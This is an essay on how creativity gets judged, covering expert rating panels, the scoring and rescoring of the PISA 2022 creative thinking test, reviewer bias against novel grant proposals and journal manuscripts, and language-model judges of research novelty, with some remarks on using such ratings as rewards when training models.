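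People with some experience agree more closely with experts. In another study that Kaufman and Baer review, talented young writers' ratings correlated with experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. But expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In a study of children's musical compositions, the three composers disagreed so much that the researcher couldn't use their ratings, while music teachers and theorists agreed. The children who served as judges agreed with one another but not with the teachers.

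In a study of paintings, experts, novices and people in between tended to agree about which figurative paintings they liked, but not about which abstract ones. If the same holds for judgments of creativity, the choice of judges will matter most for unconventional work. The judges' own originality may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. One study found that highly creative judges were stricter, while another found that more original judges gave higher ratings to more original products.

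A cheaper panel can also learn from examples. Stephen Dollinger and Marina Shafran showed five people with graduate training in psychology 16 drawings, along with experts' ratings of them. The five people's ratings of 20 new drawings then correlated at about 0.9 with the experts'. This method breaks the rule against training judges, but nobody has to put the experts' standards into words. That is useful when some of those standards are tacit, as Sadler argued about grading. The study was small, though, and Kaufman and Baer doubt that training on poems would help people judge short stories.

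### Agreement is not the same as being right

Hennessey and colleagues argue that in this method, reliability is by definition equivalent to validity, because a product is highly creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. This is consistent, but it means that a panel that agrees can't be wrong. This is a problem in the haiku study, where both panels were reliable but their ratings were almost unrelated, so they can't both have measured the same thing accurately.

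If the poets were suitable judges and the students weren't, as is usually argued in reply, then the poets' ratings are valid because of their expertise, and agreement alone isn't enough. Kaufman and colleagues concede that experts might still apply inappropriate standards, misunderstand the instructions or have a biased agenda. Experts might also share a bias against novel work, which researchers have tested for in the review of research proposals. Averaging their ratings would preserve that bias, and the judges' agreement would make the biased ratings look more trustworthy.

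A single reliability figure can also hide disagreement about the most unusual works, which matter most here. Ten judges might agree about nearly all of 205 poems but split sharply over the five strangest, and the overall figure would hardly change. As with comparative judgement, a poem that divides its readers can end up in the middle of the scale. Reporting both the average and the spread of ratings for each work would at least show which ones divided the panel.

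Some panels agree too little for their ratings to be used. *Relationships among creativity indices* left the ratings of its five expert haiku judges out of the analysis because their agreement statistic was below 0.20. This statistic is stricter than the one in the study of 205 poems, since it falls when one judge always scores a point higher than the others, but the result was still very poor. If researchers regularly drop panels like this, and some never report them, the published record will make the technique look more dependable than it is.

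The technique is also hard to define exactly because researchers apply it in so many ways. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found one study in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs and another in which 134 members of the public rated two mobile phones. Rating scales had between three and ten points. In one dataset, each judge seems to have made 3,564 ratings, which must make it very difficult to compare every work with the rest. Some researchers trained their judges or let them discuss the task first, although independence and the absence of training are central to the original method.

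Cseh and Jeffries also warn that using more judges can make the consensus look stronger than it is, as happened with the 106 students.

Long and Wang (2022), in *Dissecting Reliability and Validity Evidence of Subjective Creativity Assessment*, reviewed 84 studies and found that reliability was generally good but varied with the kind of work and the judges' expertise. Creativity ratings were closely related to ratings of novelty, as one would hope, but were much less clearly distinct from ratings of technical quality and from how much the judges liked the work. In the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, Long worries that researchers have used the method for 40 years without examining its validity enough.

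### Why scores from different panels don't compare

Judges compare the works in front of them, so a score has no fixed meaning outside that set. Baer and McKool point out that a moderately creative work will get top ratings among very uncreative ones and low ratings among very creative ones. If a developer had one panel rate a model's stories in January and another rate its new stories in June, both sets might average 3.5 even if the June stories were far better.

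Baer and McKool's remedy is to mix in a few works whose creativity earlier judges have established. If the new stories score higher relative to these anchor works with the June panel than they did with the January panel, the model has probably improved. This works best if the anchors cover a wide range of quality. They should probably also include some unusual works, since a panel's ratings of conventional works are little evidence of how it treats unconventional ones.

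The problem is less serious for training, where the algorithm compares responses within a group anyway. But if 16 stories are almost equally good, judges told to use the whole scale from 1 to 6 will exaggerate tiny differences, and the model will learn from them as if they were important.

### Technical polish and one useful instruction

Amabile tested early on whether judges were rewarding good technique instead of creativity. In one study of collages, which Baer and McKool summarise, creativity ratings correlated at 0.81 with novel use of materials, but at only 0.13 with technical goodness and −0.26 with neatness.

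The result doesn't hold for every task. Jeffries (2015) notes in *A CAT with caveats* that correlations between creativity and technical goodness reached 0.77 elsewhere in Amabile's research. Judges may have confused the two, or people who have better ideas may also be better at carrying them out. If judges did confuse them, a skilful, conventional work could be rated more creative than a rougher, more original one. Language models usually write fluent, grammatical prose, so a panel that rewards polish could easily overrate their creativity.

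Jeffries tried to reduce this effect in graphic design, where two earlier panels had reached reliabilities of only 0.56 and 0.69. Sixteen professional designers rated 60 works by students. Half were designs in which the lettering of a word conveyed its meaning, and half were pairs of images that made an interesting combination. For each task, Jeffries randomly gave eight designers ordinary instructions and the other eight a version changed to say that creativity was the only criterion and that they should set aside overlapping qualities such as technical execution and aesthetic appeal.

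The designers who received this instruction agreed more. Reliability rose from 0.73 to 0.82 for the lettering and from 0.75 to 0.80 for the images. These figures correspond to a rise in the average correlation between two judges from about 0.25 to 0.36 for the lettering and from about 0.27 to 0.33 for the images. Jeffries calls the differences slight and didn't test whether they could be due to chance. With eight judges in each group, they quite possibly are. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

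Still, unlike a criterion such as "named protagonist", which describes what a work should look like, Jeffries's instruction only told the judges what to ignore, so they could reward a quality that nobody had anticipated. A rubric for stories could similarly tell judges not to give credit for polish or length, without listing the features of a good story.

Telling judges to ignore information may not fully work, however. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which students rated collages by children and adults. Some students received the artists' real ages, some received false ages and others received none. Both groups given ages rated the collages as more creative than the group given none did. Only 6 of 33 judges said they had taken age into account, and two more said they had tried not to. If information about the maker affects ratings this easily, withholding it is safer than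 asking judges to disregard it.

### Prize-winning stories and allegations of AI writing

In 2026, critics alleged that language models had written some prize-winning stories. Like consensual panels, literary juries rely on readers' judgement, although prize judges often confer before choosing a winner. Even if a model did write a winning story, that wouldn't show that the jury had misjudged its quality, since a panel that rates anonymous texts isn't testing who wrote them.

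A jury could overrate the originality of a machine-written story that looks fresh beside the other entries but closely resembles thousands of stories by the same model that the judges have never read. Adding typical model outputs to the comparison set would help, and the judges wouldn't need to know which texts came from a model.

The allegations are weak evidence about panels unless someone can establish who wrote the stories. AI detectors can't do this alone, because they only estimate from patterns in a text how likely it is that a machine wrote it. They can flag human writing or miss machine writing that a person has edited. Drafts, notes and revision records are better evidence of authorship, but they don't show whether a story deserved to win.

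## The PISA creative thinking test and its rescoring

Expert panels are too slow for a test that more than 100,000 students take, and ratings by panels in different countries aren't on a common scale. Test designers have long used a faster method. They collect the common answers to a task in advance and count any other relevant answer as original. In 2022, the international test PISA used a version of this method to score creative thinking. Researchers later rescored a sample of the same answers, giving each an overall score and separate scores for three criteria. Comparing these scores shows how much of an overall judgement a short list of criteria can capture.

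### Originality as absence from a list

Connolly, Lowthian and colleagues (2026), in *The philosophical, methodological and empirical problems in OECD’s approach to creativity*, write that early tests of divergent thinking scored four things: how many answers people gave, how many categories the answers covered, how far people developed an idea, and how original the answers were. The best-known examples are the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which E. Paul Torrance first published in 1966. One common way of scoring them uses a list of answers that many earlier test-takers gave. A relevant answer earns a point for originality only if it isn't on the list.

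A fixed list avoids the large sample penalty because an answer's score no longer depends on how many other people take the test. But lists go out of date. Nobody in 1966 would have suggested using a brick to prop up a phone for a video call, so that answer would still earn a point under a list from that year, although plenty of people might think of it today.

The list of common answers is a preset criterion, but it is much easier to write than the lighthouse rubric, whose author had to guess what a good story would contain. The list's author only needs a few hundred sample answers to find out what most people write, and doesn't have to foresee the original ones. However, the list doesn't account for quality, so a weak uncommon answer earns the same point as a brilliant one.

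### How PISA scored a conversation between the Sun and the Earth

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests 15-year-olds in a survey called PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The OECD's *Measuring creative thinking* describes PISA's first test of creative thinking, which had 32 tasks and was given in 64 countries and economies. In 12 tasks, students gave two or three ideas that had to differ from one another. In 11, they gave a single original idea, and in the other 9 they improved somebody else's idea in an original way.

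The OECD's *PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Framework* sets out the procedure for scoring a single original idea:

1. The coder decides whether the response is appropriate, meaning that it has the required form and connects with the task. An inappropriate response gets no credit.
2. The coder compares an appropriate response with a list of conventional themes for that task, which the OECD compiled from students' answers in pilot studies. A response that matches none of them counts as original and gets full credit.
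3. If the response does match a conventional theme, the coder decides whether the student has developed the theme in an original way. If so, it gets full credit, and if not, partial credit.

In a task called Space Comic, students filled in six speech boxes in a comic strip conversation between the Sun and the Earth. The list had two conventional themes. One was heat, temperature, weather or seasons, and the other was environmental damage or global warming. The OECD published three students' dialogues as examples. The first was about heat and did nothing unusual with it, so it got partial credit. The second was about the relationship between the Sun and the Earth and mentioned their gravitational attraction. That isn't a conventional theme, so it got full credit without going through step 3. The third was about seasons, but it also got full credit because the student added original details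 about the Sun's brightness and made the conversation funny.

Step 3 matters for work that is original in its form. The lighthouse story told as a maintenance log might well match a conventional theme, such as a keeper's memories of the job, but a coder could still give it full credit for the way it treats the theme. It would then score higher than the competent conventional story, which it couldn't do under the lighthouse rubric.

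However, an excellent story couldn't score higher than a much weaker one that also counted as original. In Space Comic, the colours of the Sun and the Earth were an acceptable original theme. A dull exchange in which the Earth says the Sun is yellow and the Sun replies that the Earth is blue would therefore seem to qualify for full credit.

### Why the OECD accepted this limit

The OECD needed coders in dozens of countries to make the same decision about the same answer. It reasoned that judgments of an idea's value are more open to cultural bias than judgments of how common it is, so the rules concentrated on how common ideas were. Coders only had to decide whether a response was original enough, which also left less room for national marking habits, such as preferring the middle or the extremes of a scale. The OECD didn't aim to single out exceptionally creative individuals, because PISA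 is meant to describe what students in general can do.

The OECD did not entirely fix the rules in advance, either. After the main test, it examined how often different themes occurred in each country and adjusted the rules for some tasks. This safeguard is sensible because a theme that looked unusual in a small pilot may be common among thousands of students.

The OECD's *Scoring methods and coding design in the PISA CT Rescoring project* acknowledges that the 2022 scoring could not identify the most creative responses in each country and did not evaluate their overall creative value. This limitation may be acceptable in an international survey. It would be a more serious problem for a reward in reinforcement learning, because once a model's responses were all sufficiently uncommon, the reward would not train the model to improve them further.

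### Criticisms of the credit scale

The three levels of credit also combine two different abilities. Myszkowski and colleagues point out that a response must be appropriate to earn partial credit, and also original or diverse to earn full credit. PISA's statistical model, the generalized partial credit model, treats both steps as measures of the same ability. Suppose partial credit is worth 1 point and full credit 2. A student who gives ten sensible, conventional answers gets 10 points, and so does a student who gives five original answers and five irrelevant ones, although they need different help. Myszkowski and colleagues propose models that treat the coder's decisions as separate branches of a tree and estimate each ability separately.

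Connolly and colleagues object that the OECD's definition reduces originality to statistical infrequency and value to minimal appropriateness. They add that the instructions to students stressed only originality, even though the coders also checked for appropriateness. They found strong correlations between creative thinking scores and scores in reading (0.72), mathematics (0.71) and science (0.71). These could mean that creative ideas depend on knowledge, or that the test partly measures general academic ability. They are wary of these figures because PISA estimates students' creative thinking partly from their results in other subjects and, by one account, about 70% of the sample answered no creative thinking task.

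A worldwide list of conventional themes may also fail to reflect what is conventional in a particular country, since an idea that every student there has heard of may be rare in the international pool. In *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment*, Cen, Bokhove and McIntyre analysed answers from 137,851 students in ten groups of culturally similar countries. In 25 of 30 tasks, students with the same estimated ability had different chances of scoring well depending on their group. The size of the difference varied a lot, and they treat it as a reason to examine a task, not as proof that the task is unfair. They suggest possible causes including unfamiliar scenarios and a format that favours students used to producing many ideas quickly over those trained to filter their ideas first.

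### Scoring nearly 38,000 answers again

The rescoring project aimed to measure what the 2022 rules had left out. According to the OECD's *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking*, over 100 judges scored nearly 38,000 responses from 14,830 students in 16 country-language groups across 14 countries (Canada, for example, had an English group and a French one). The responses came from seven of the original tasks, with an average of about 340 per task in each group.

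According to the OECD's *Creative minds in action*, judges first gave each response a holistic score from 1 (least creative) to 7 (most creative), with 0 for missing or clearly inappropriate answers. They read all the responses to a task before scoring it and aimed for a bell-shaped distribution. Like scores from separate expert panels, these scores are relative and can only be compared within a group.

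The judges then scored the ideas on separate criteria:

| Criterion | Scale | What the judge considered |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0–2 | Whether the idea follows the instructions and constraints and is relevant |
| Originality | 0–3 | Whether it is uncommon, different, imaginative or innovative |
| Value | 0–3 | Whether it is useful and has an impact for its stated purpose |

If the judges gave an idea 0 for appropriateness, they did not score it further. If a task called for several ideas, the judges scored each one and then gave the whole response a mark for flexibility, meaning how much the ideas differed.

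For both methods, two judges scored at least 100 responses to each task in each group, or all of them if there were fewer. Their scores had to correlate above 0.75, and they discussed and adjusted their standards if necessary, whereas judges in consensual assessment don't confer. One judge then scored the rest. For the holistic scores, the judges also had a simple general rubric, and the OECD told them to consider appropriateness, novelty, value and usefulness together. The judges worked in creativity research, where novelty and value are the standard criteria. So even the holistic scores were influenced by preset criteria.

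For two problem-solving tasks, Food Waste and The Exhibit, the judges also placed each idea on a map of possible solutions. The map is a tree whose main branches are general approaches and whose smaller branches are specific ways of carrying them out. For example, the coding guide for another PISA task, about making a library accessible to wheelchair users, separates changes to the building from human help and technological help. A ramp and a lift would be different ways of changing the building. Cassotti and colleagues, who describe the theory behind the maps, use them to find fixation, the tendency to keep returning to familiar solutions. The maps show which branches students neglect without requiring anyone to judge how good the solutions on them are. The maps are supposed to cover all possible solutions, but judges might place an idea that no mapmaker had thought of on the nearest familiar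 branch.

### How much the three criteria explained

The OECD found that appropriateness, originality and value together accounted for about 66% of the variation in holistic scores, on average. This percentage, usually written R², compares the actual scores with the scores that a statistical model predicts from the criteria:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the holistic scores)

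With an R² of 0.66, the prediction errors have a standard deviation about 0.58 times that of the scores, since √(1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.58. If the holistic scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the predictions would typically miss by about three-quarters of a point on the 1-to-7 scale. Predictions that accurate can separate good responses from poor ones but often can't identify the better of two good ones.

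Some of the other 34% is noise in the judges' scores, so not all of it reflects qualities missing from the criteria. If the criterion scores share no errors with the holistic scores, the share of variation they can explain is at most the holistic scores' reliability. The table shows what an R² of 66% would mean at three levels of reliability.

| Reliability of holistic scores | Most that any criteria could explain | Left unexplained, apart from noise | Share of the consistent variation explained |
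|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 9 points | 88% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 14 points | 83% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 24 points | 73% |

A reliability of around 0.8 is reasonable, since the two judges' scores had to correlate above 0.75. At that reliability, everything the three criteria missed accounts for only 14 percentage points. The true reliability may have been lower, because most responses were scored by a single judge, whose scores were no longer checked against a colleague's.

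The match may also be artificially close. Judges finished the holistic scoring before they started on the criteria, and the same people may well have done both. Some teams were small. The OECD lists three people for Chile, including the team's leader. A judge who remembered giving a response 7 would probably hesitate to give it 1 for originality. University teachers do something similar when they adjust separate marks to fit an overall grade. Even a judge who didn't remember the score, but was especially fond of jokes about the Sun, might overrate the same response both times. The criteria scores would then explain some of the effect of personal taste on the holistic scores, and the ceiling in the table would no longer apply.

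Other features of the project also lower the figure. The criterion scores are noisy, and with only three or four levels per criterion, quite different ideas can get the same mark. The criteria may also interact. The OECD's *What makes creative ideas creative* cites research that found such interactions in judges' assessments of overall creativity. Suppose a judge gives 7 to an idea that scores 3 for both originality and value, but only 1 to an idea that scores 0 for either. Raising originality from 0 to 3 then adds 6 points if value is 3 and nothing if value is 0. No weighted sum can reproduce this pattern, because it would add the same amount in both cases. Both relevant criteria are already on the list, so adding more wouldn't solve the problem.

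It isn't clear whether the inflation or the losses are greater, so 66% doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what criteria can capture. In a better test, different people would produce the two sets of scores, and at least two judges would score every response in each set.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the strongest version of Sadler's claim that lists omit important criteria, because three broad criteria captured most of what these judges saw in short answers by 15-year-olds. But one of the three was originality, and judges were free to decide what was imaginative about each idea. A rubric made up of narrow requirements such as "named protagonist" can't be expected to work as well. A story of several pages can also have many more unforeseen qualities than a title or a suggestion for saving bees.

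The model may also make large errors on the most original responses without much effect on the average, because those responses are a small part of the sample. Researchers could check whether the holistic scores of highly original responses were usually higher than the model predicted. If they were, a rubric reward with the same criteria and weights would underrate those responses, even with an R² of 66%.

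### How much originality counted in different countries

The OECD also calculated each criterion's unique contribution, the variation that it alone explains. Originality contributed the most on average, but appropriateness contributed the most in Greece, Colombia, Chile and Korea. Value often contributed more than appropriateness, but it contributed more than originality only in Greece, Korea and Italy.

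Judges in some countries may care less about originality, but the students' answers could produce the same pattern. If almost every idea in a group scored 0 or 1 for originality, those scores would vary too little to explain much of the difference in holistic scores, even if the judges considered originality extremely important. The OECD reports that students in Chile and Greece, two of the four countries where appropriateness came first, were particularly weak at coming up with original ideas. It also suggests that judges may expect more before calling an idea original in such everyday tasks. With few judges per country, personal tastes could also look like national ones.

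Originality may matter more at the top of the scale than in the middle. According to the OECD's *Annex B. Figures and tables available online*, ideas scored higher on average for value than for originality, but the most creative answers were more original than valuable. This would make sense if an idea's value were enough to earn a good score but not an outstanding one. A rubric whose weights were fitted to ordinary responses might then give originality too little weight for the best ones.

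### Why commoner ideas scored higher

In Food Waste and The Exhibit, the five most common types of idea made up more than 60% of all ideas. Nearly half the ideas for Food Waste were on a single small branch of the map. The OECD's *Thinking outside or inside the box* reports that in the tasks that called for two or three different ideas, over a third of students failed to produce ideas the judges considered sufficiently different.

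Asking for more ideas seemed to help students find a creative one. About half had at least one creative idea in tasks that asked for several ideas, compared with a quarter in tasks that asked for a single original idea. Most of this difference could come from having more attempts. If each idea independently had a 25% chance of being creative, 44% of students with two attempts and 58% with three would have at least one creative idea. So the result doesn't show that asking for variety makes each idea more creative.

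Students with more common types of idea scored higher on overall idea quality, which is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants to reward originality. The OECD's tables measure overall quality by adding the scores for appropriateness, originality and value, for a maximum of 8. Uncommon ideas should have scored higher on originality. If they did, the common ones must have outscored them by a larger margin on appropriateness and value combined.

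The uncommon ideas may have deserved their lower scores. People often repeat solutions that work, and an idea may be rare because most people considered it and saw that it wouldn't. Students were also far more likely to ignore the constraints in The Exhibit, the harder of the two tasks. Suppose that 20% of uncommon ideas and 5% of common ones break the constraints and score 0, and that the rest of both groups average 5 out of 8. The common ideas would then average 4.75 and the uncommon ones 4.0, even if the judges had no prejudice against unusual ideas.

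The students may have differed too. Those who stayed with common types of idea were more likely to be girls and to come from advantaged families, two groups that scored higher on the test in general. They may have explained their ideas more clearly or taken the test more seriously. A well-explained common idea could easily score higher than an uncommon one written hastily in a few words.

But a penalty on unfamiliar ideas would produce the same result. Judges have probably seen common solutions to food waste work in real life, so they can confidently give those solutions a 3 for value. They have to imagine the consequences of a solution they have never encountered, and a cautious judge might give it a 1 or 2 because its value is uncertain, even if it would work just as well.

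Merit probably explains at least part of the gap, especially in The Exhibit, but we can't tell how much from these scores. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite common and uncommon ideas to the same length and clarity, discard any that break the constraints, and have other experts estimate how well each would work. For food waste, they could also try some of the ideas in school canteens and weigh what students throw away. If uncommon ideas that worked equally well still got lower scores for value, the judges would be penalizing unfamiliarity.

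## Reviewers judging novel research proposals

In the PISA rescoring, judges may have marked down some solutions to food waste just because they had never seen anyone try them. If experts generally do this, a developer who replaces a rubric with an expert panel will still penalize originality and will pay far more for the scores. Science is a good place to look for this problem, because funding agencies and journals say they want new ideas but leave much of the choice to expert peer reviewers.

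### A grant competition with 142 reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals, each from a single applicant, which 142 of its researchers reviewed. Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided the proposals into ten groups of 15 and randomly assigned each reviewer one group, so each proposal received about 14 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research". Because this is a holistic score on one very broad criterion, a narrow list of requirements can't explain a low score.

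Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty without asking the reviewers:

1. A trained librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical research. The average was about 12 terms.
2. The researchers listed every pair of terms in a proposal. N terms make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 terms make 66.
3. They looked for each pair in PubMed, a database with about 21 million articles at the time, and calculated the share of pairs that no earlier article had combined.
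4. They ranked the proposals by this share and turned the ranks into percentiles.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, with a standard error of 0.64. This is a large penalty, about one standard deviation of all the scores. Scores rose with novelty at first and then fell, with most of the fall occurring among the most novel fifth of the proposals.

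The random assignment doesn't show that novelty caused the low scores, because nobody can randomly make a proposal more novel without changing the rest of it. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted statistically for the proposal's topic, length, references and figures, and for the applicant's publications and citations. These adjustments explained almost as much of the variation in scores as a separate adjustment for every proposal would have. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that they left out little of importance. Adding more facts about the applicants raised the estimated penalty slightly, to 3.10 points.

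Without any adjustments, though, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted figure could still be right. If stronger applicants wrote more novel proposals, their strength would hide a penalty in the raw scores. But the adjusted figure comes from 689 scores of at most 72 proposals, all by the university's own staff. With so few proposals, a model with many adjustments for topic can fit the scores closely even if it hasn't isolated the effect of novelty. An applicant's publication record is also a poor measure of a particular proposal's quality. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average.

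Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those furthest from it, perhaps because they noticed more of its faults. How close their research was didn't measurably change the penalty on novelty. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so if the penalty is real, most of them share it, and averaging more scores won't remove it.

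*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites two more funding studies with similar findings. One found that the European Research Council penalised high-risk research, and the other found that a Swiss funding programme gave lower ratings to scientists with a record of novel work.

### Uncertainty and a running shoe

In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) suggest that people who say they want new ideas reject them because novelty makes them uncertain whether an idea will work, and people dislike uncertainty. Because few people will admit to disliking creativity, they used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. If someone is faster when words like "novel" share a key with words like "vomit" than with words like "rainbow", the researcher infers a negative association.

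In the first experiment, 28 of 73 participants heard that they might win extra money in a lottery, which made them feel uncertain. They averaged 0.15 on a measure where positive scores mean a bias against creativity relative to practicality. The other participants averaged −0.23, a bias in favour of creativity. When asked directly, both groups had similar, positive attitudes to creativity.

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has either only one correct solution or more than one. They then rated a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric and cool the foot. Students who had argued for a single solution rated the shoe's creativity 5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76 from the others. The single-solution group also showed more implicit bias against creativity, but this explains little of the difference. When Mueller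 and colleagues controlled for this bias, the effect of the essay fell only from 0.64 to 0.56 points.

The students rated only one idea and no ordinary shoe for comparison, so arguing for a single correct answer might have made them harsher about any idea, not just a novel one. They were undergraduates rather than experts, and they judged how creative the shoe was, not whether anyone should make it. The second experiment does replicate the first one's main result with a different source of uncertainty, although the same team ran both.

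*Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that expertise helped people recognise and select novel ideas, while being in a decision-maker role made them worse at both. Data from a company's platform for employees' ideas supported both findings for selection. The study suggests that the same expert might be more open to a strange idea when scoring it for research than when responsible for choosing it, though it is not a replication of Mueller and colleagues' experiments.

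### Journals that favoured novel manuscripts

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence against a general penalty for novelty. The study uses records of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals in the physical sciences. Unlike most research on publishing, it includes rejected manuscripts.

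They measured novelty using the journals that each manuscript cited. For every pair of journals in the reference list, they calculated how unusual it was for papers to cite the two together, then ranked the pairs from most to least unusual. A manuscript's novelty depended on the pair a tenth of the way down this ranking, and its conventionality on the pair in the middle. A manuscript could therefore be both very novel and very conventional if its references included a few unusual pairs among mostly common ones.

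Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for conventionality and other features. The overall acceptance rate was 32%. Conventionality had a larger effect, and journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. *Cell* was an exception and preferred less conventional work.

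Much of the preference for novelty came from editors. They were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review, by 5.6 points overall and 14.5 at *Cell*. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, they favoured the novel ones. The reviewers themselves were roughly neutral, although those for the physical science journals leaned slightly towards novelty. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021) also looked at manuscripts that two journals had reviewed, and found that editors differed in how they responded to novelty in the same manuscripts.

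Novel papers may still face more difficulty before publication. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes Liang, Mao and Li's study of about 700,000 publications, in which more novel papers spent longer with journals before being published.

### Why grants and journals might give different results

The two main studies define "novelty" differently. Work with 7 startling pairs and 59 routine ones would count as highly novel on Teplitskiy and colleagues' measure, because the pair a tenth of the way down the ranking from most to least startling is one of the 7. It would also count as conventional, because the middle pair is routine. On Boudreau and colleagues' measure, only 11% of its pairs would be new, so it would rank far below a proposal with 40 new pairs. But the middle pair in that second proposal would be startling, which would make it unconventional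 on Teplitskiy and colleagues' measure, and most of the journals also accepted unconventional work less often.

The results may therefore conflict less than they appear to. Reviewers may welcome a few surprising combinations in otherwise familiar work and resist work that is almost entirely unfamiliar. The lighthouse story told as a maintenance log seems closer to the first kind, since its form is unusual but its setting and central character are easy to recognise.

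A third definition of novelty relies on the reviewers' own opinions. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe a study by Machado of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to win funding. This seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, but reviewers who like a proposal may be more likely to call it novel. If they dismiss a truly new idea as confused, it counts as neither novel nor good, so the results don't show that a novel idea was penalized.

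Selection could also hide a penalty for novelty at journals. Suppose authors submit conventional papers of quality 4 out of 10 or better but, expecting harsher reviews, submit novel ones only if they reach 7. Reviewers could then take a point off every novel paper and still give all of them at least 6, while many conventional papers got less. Comparing manuscripts that reviewers rated equally doesn't solve this, since those ratings may already include the penalty.

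Studies of published papers alone are even harder to interpret. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited) than expected. Social Science Space puts the difference at 18% for highly novel papers. Editors at leading journals may have rejected these papers, or their authors may never have submitted them there. In the grant competition, selection may have worked the other way. A six-page proposal takes much less effort than a finished study, so researchers could have entered more half-formed novel ideas.

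Reviewers also have more evidence when they judge finished work. A journal reviewer can check whether a strange method produced good results, while a grant reviewer has to imagine the results. An expert judging a language model's research plan is in the grant reviewer's position because nobody has carried out the plan, whereas a story is complete when the expert reads it. If this explains the difference, experts are more likely to penalize novelty in plans than in stories.

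Evidence also conflicts on whether judges disagree more about novel work. According to Nautilus, five studies by Johnson and Proudfoot, covering business pitches, films, abstract art and unusual sandwiches, found that people disagreed more about the value of more novel ideas. A University of Utah article on the same research reports that people took this disagreement as a bad sign and became less willing to support the idea. In the Contagious interview *We already knew there’s a bias against creativity*, Johnson says this makes consensual assessment somewhat less trustworthy. But Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement about novel proposals, and University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) reports the same for the journals Teplitskiy and colleagues studied. Scientists who share a training may react more alike than film audiences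 do.

### Research questions that sound novel

Language models can make the opposite mistake and overrate work that merely looks new. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They then gave several models the earlier work that had influenced each paper and asked for five new questions. Two LLM judges scored the models' questions and the papers' own from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed gaps in earlier research.

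For 50 cases, two human experts compared the authors' question with the best of five by the model gpt-5.5, without knowing which was which. They used the same rubric for non-obviousness as the LLM judges, but reached very different verdicts:

| Judge | Preferred gpt-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
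| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Taking the best of five gave the model an advantage with the LLM judges. If six questions are equally good and there are no ties, the best of any five will beat the sixth in 5 cases out of 6, or 83%. Gemini's 41 out of 50 is 82%, so it may have had no particular preference for gpt-5.5's questions. The experts saw only one of the five questions, so the model didn't have this advantage with them. This reduces the contrast between the LLM judges and the experts, but it doesn't explain why both experts preferred the authors' questions. Those questions came from published, highly cited papers, so they were probably better than average.

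The experts agreed in 60% of cases. They would have agreed in about 49% by chance, given how often each preferred the authors' question. So they shared a general preference but often disagreed about particular questions.

The reviewers complained that many of the model's questions copied the form of a research gap but stayed too close to one earlier paper. The original rubric did not cover this. Sinhahajari and colleagues then added a criterion for narrowness and asked Gemini to score it from 0 (broadest) to 3 (narrowest). gpt-5.5's questions averaged 1.35, and the authors' questions averaged 0.47. An LLM judge could therefore detect narrowness once the researchers had turned this emergent criterion into a preset one, which suggests that the original criteria were partly at fault, as well as the judges.

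A simple measure of difference would have missed the problem. By that measure, the models' questions were more novel, because the authors' questions were closer in wording and meaning to the earlier papers. The LLM judges therefore showed no penalty on novelty here, but they did seem to favor questions that looked novel.

Experts can also misjudge novelty. Brown's *The Novelty Problem* describes an experiment in which 79 expert reviewers rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from human researchers. After people carried out the ideas, the novelty ratings of the models' ideas fell by about one point, while those of the human ideas barely changed. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that human reviewers gave higher scores for empirical novelty to papers that cited a larger share of recent work. Recent references may accompany new findings, but researchers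 can easily add them to a paper that has no new findings.

### Abstracts that say they are new

Kousha and Thelwall studied the language of novelty on a much larger scale, using 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models had scored the articles on the assessment's scale of 1 to 4 after reading only their titles and abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall looked for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "an innovative approach", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts.

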